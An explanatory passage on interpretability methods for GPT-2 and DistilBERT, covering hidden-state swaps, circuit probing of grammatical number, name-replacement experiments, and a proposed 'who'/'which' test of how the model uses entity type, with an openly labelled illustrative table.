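State swapping avoids the question of how far to push the hidden state. The researcher runs GPT-2 on "They talked about Reuters" and saves the hidden state at the name at one layer. They then run GPT-2 on "They talked about Ekeus", replace the state at the name with the saved one at the same layer, and let the model continue. The new state is at least one that GPT-2 produces by itself.

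A full swap transfers everything about Reuters, including its identity. To change only the type, the researcher can swap part of the state:

$$h' = h_{\text{Ekeus}} + Q\,(h_{\text{Reuters}} - h_{\text{Ekeus}})$$

*Q* projects onto a few type directions, so the rest of the state still comes from "Ekeus". One control uses a random projection of the same dimension. Another swaps in a different person, which should not change any behaviour that depends only on type.

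Lepori and colleagues give an example where partial swaps work well. They trained a one-layer GPT-2 to compute *a*² − *b*² (again as a remainder), which a model can do by squaring the numbers first or by multiplying (*a* + *b*) by (*a* − *b*). They searched for a part of the hidden state that acts as *a*², so that swapping it gives the answer for a different *a*, and did the same for the other terms. The swap succeeded 98% of the time for *a*² and 99% for −*b*², but only 1% for *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. The model therefore squares the numbers first. The method needs a complete hypothesis about how the variables determine the output, which is easy to write for arithmetic but much harder for ordinary text.

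Swaps have another problem in a layer sweep, because later tokens can attend to the name at every block. A swap at layer 8 can't undo what they copied in blocks 1 to 8, and a swap at layer 12 comes too late to affect them at all, even if a probe can still read the name's type perfectly there.

### Grammatical number in GPT-2

The clearest comparison in GPT-2 between what probes can read and what the model uses concerns grammatical number. To predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", GPT-2 needs the information that "keys" is plural. Lepori and colleagues found that linear probes on GPT-2 small and medium could read number early and then stayed at ceiling throughout the network. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show where the model uses this information.

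Their own method, circuit probing, searches the weights instead. It takes one attention or MLP sublayer, freezes its weights, and learns which neurons to keep so that the sublayer's outputs fall into two groups, singular and plural. A penalty limits how many neurons it keeps. The researchers then switch off the selected neurons in the full model and check whether it still gives the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. As a control, they switch off the same number of neurons, chosen at random from those not selected.

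They first looked for the neurons that determine whether a noun is singular or plural. In GPT-2 small, these were in the first block's MLP. Switching them off reduced subject-verb agreement nearly to chance, while the random controls had no substantial effect. In GPT-2 medium, the first two MLPs mattered most.

A separate experiment tested which neurons supply the subject's number at the last token before the verb. In GPT-2 small, attention in the seventh of twelve blocks had the largest effect, and the same block mattered most for choosing between "themselves" and "himself" or "herself". In GPT-2 medium, the eighth of 24 blocks mattered most for these pronouns. No single circuit in that model had a large effect on verbs, perhaps because several blocks perform the same function.

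If entity type behaves in the same way, a middle layer could be important without having the highest probe accuracy. Early MLPs would make the type readable at the name, and attention in a middle block would move it to the token where the model uses it. Circuit probing is limited because a neuron usually contributes to more than one function and because the method can't establish that a computation is absent.

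### Replacing names in the text

A researcher can also leave the hidden states alone and change the names. Schouten, Bloem and Vossen (2022), in *Probing the representations of named entities in Transformer-based Language Models*, did this with DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. They trained seven copies to sort news articles into 12 topics, then replaced the names in the articles:

| Names in the article | Accuracy |
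|---|---|
| Original | 85.9% |
| Random tokens | 78.4% |
| Random other names | 76.0% |
| Other names of the same type | 75.4% |

Replacing names with other names did more harm than replacing them with random tokens, even though it makes more natural sentences. The seven copies also agreed more with each other, so the new names seem to have made them confidently predict the wrong topic. DistilBERT therefore uses names for this task. But choosing new names of the same type didn't reduce the harm, and Schouten and colleagues conclude that they have no new evidence that the model uses type.

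News topics are a poor test of this, however. Stories about elections and earthquakes both mention people, places and organisations, so an entity's type is little help in predicting the topic, while a particular name can be almost enough to identify it. A test of type needs an output that depends almost entirely on type.

### A test with "who" and "which"

English relative pronouns come close. After "They talked about Ekeus," GPT-2 should prefer "who", and after "They talked about Reuters," it should prefer "which". The preference can be measured at the comma as

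$$D = \log p(\text{who}) - \log p(\text{which})$$

The researcher would first keep only names for which unmodified GPT-2 makes the right choice, and compute the type direction from a separate set of names. The next step is to add this direction to the name's hidden state at one layer, record the change in *D*, and repeat for every layer. Some invented results for layer 4 show the calculation:

| Run | *p*(who) | *p*(which) | *D* |
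|---|---|---|---|
| "Ekeus" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.71 |
| "Reuters" | 0.03 | 0.24 | −2.08 |
| "Ekeus" plus the type direction | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| "Ekeus" plus a random vector | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.64 |

The type direction closes (2.71 − 0.29) / (2.71 + 2.08), or 51%, of the gap between the two names, and the random vector closes about 1%. Swapping in the hidden state from another person's name should also leave *D* nearly unchanged. If it doesn't, GPT-2 is responding to something more specific than type.

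If a name has several tokens, attention at the comma can also draw on the earlier ones, whose hidden states still encode a person. The researcher should therefore change the hidden states of all the name's tokens or begin with single-token names. Checking unrelated predictions, such as whether GPT-2 can still repeat the name later in the text, would show how much else the intervention has damaged.

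As with a swap, the effect would have to fall to zero by layer 12. To find out which blocks move the type information from the name to the comma, the researcher can disable the comma's attention to the name in one block at a time. If disabling it in blocks 5 to 7 removes most of the preference, GPT-2 uses the name's type for this choice in the middle of the network, regardless of the probe's accuracy at layer 10.

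Of the experiments above, Elazar and colleagues' layer-by-layer erasure of entity labels is the closest to this test, but it used BERT and included words that aren't names. A single pronoun test would not settle whether GPT-2 uses the type information either. GPT-2 predicts the token after a name from the name's own final hidden state, so type could still matter at layer 12 when it affects that token, as with "said" after a person's name.
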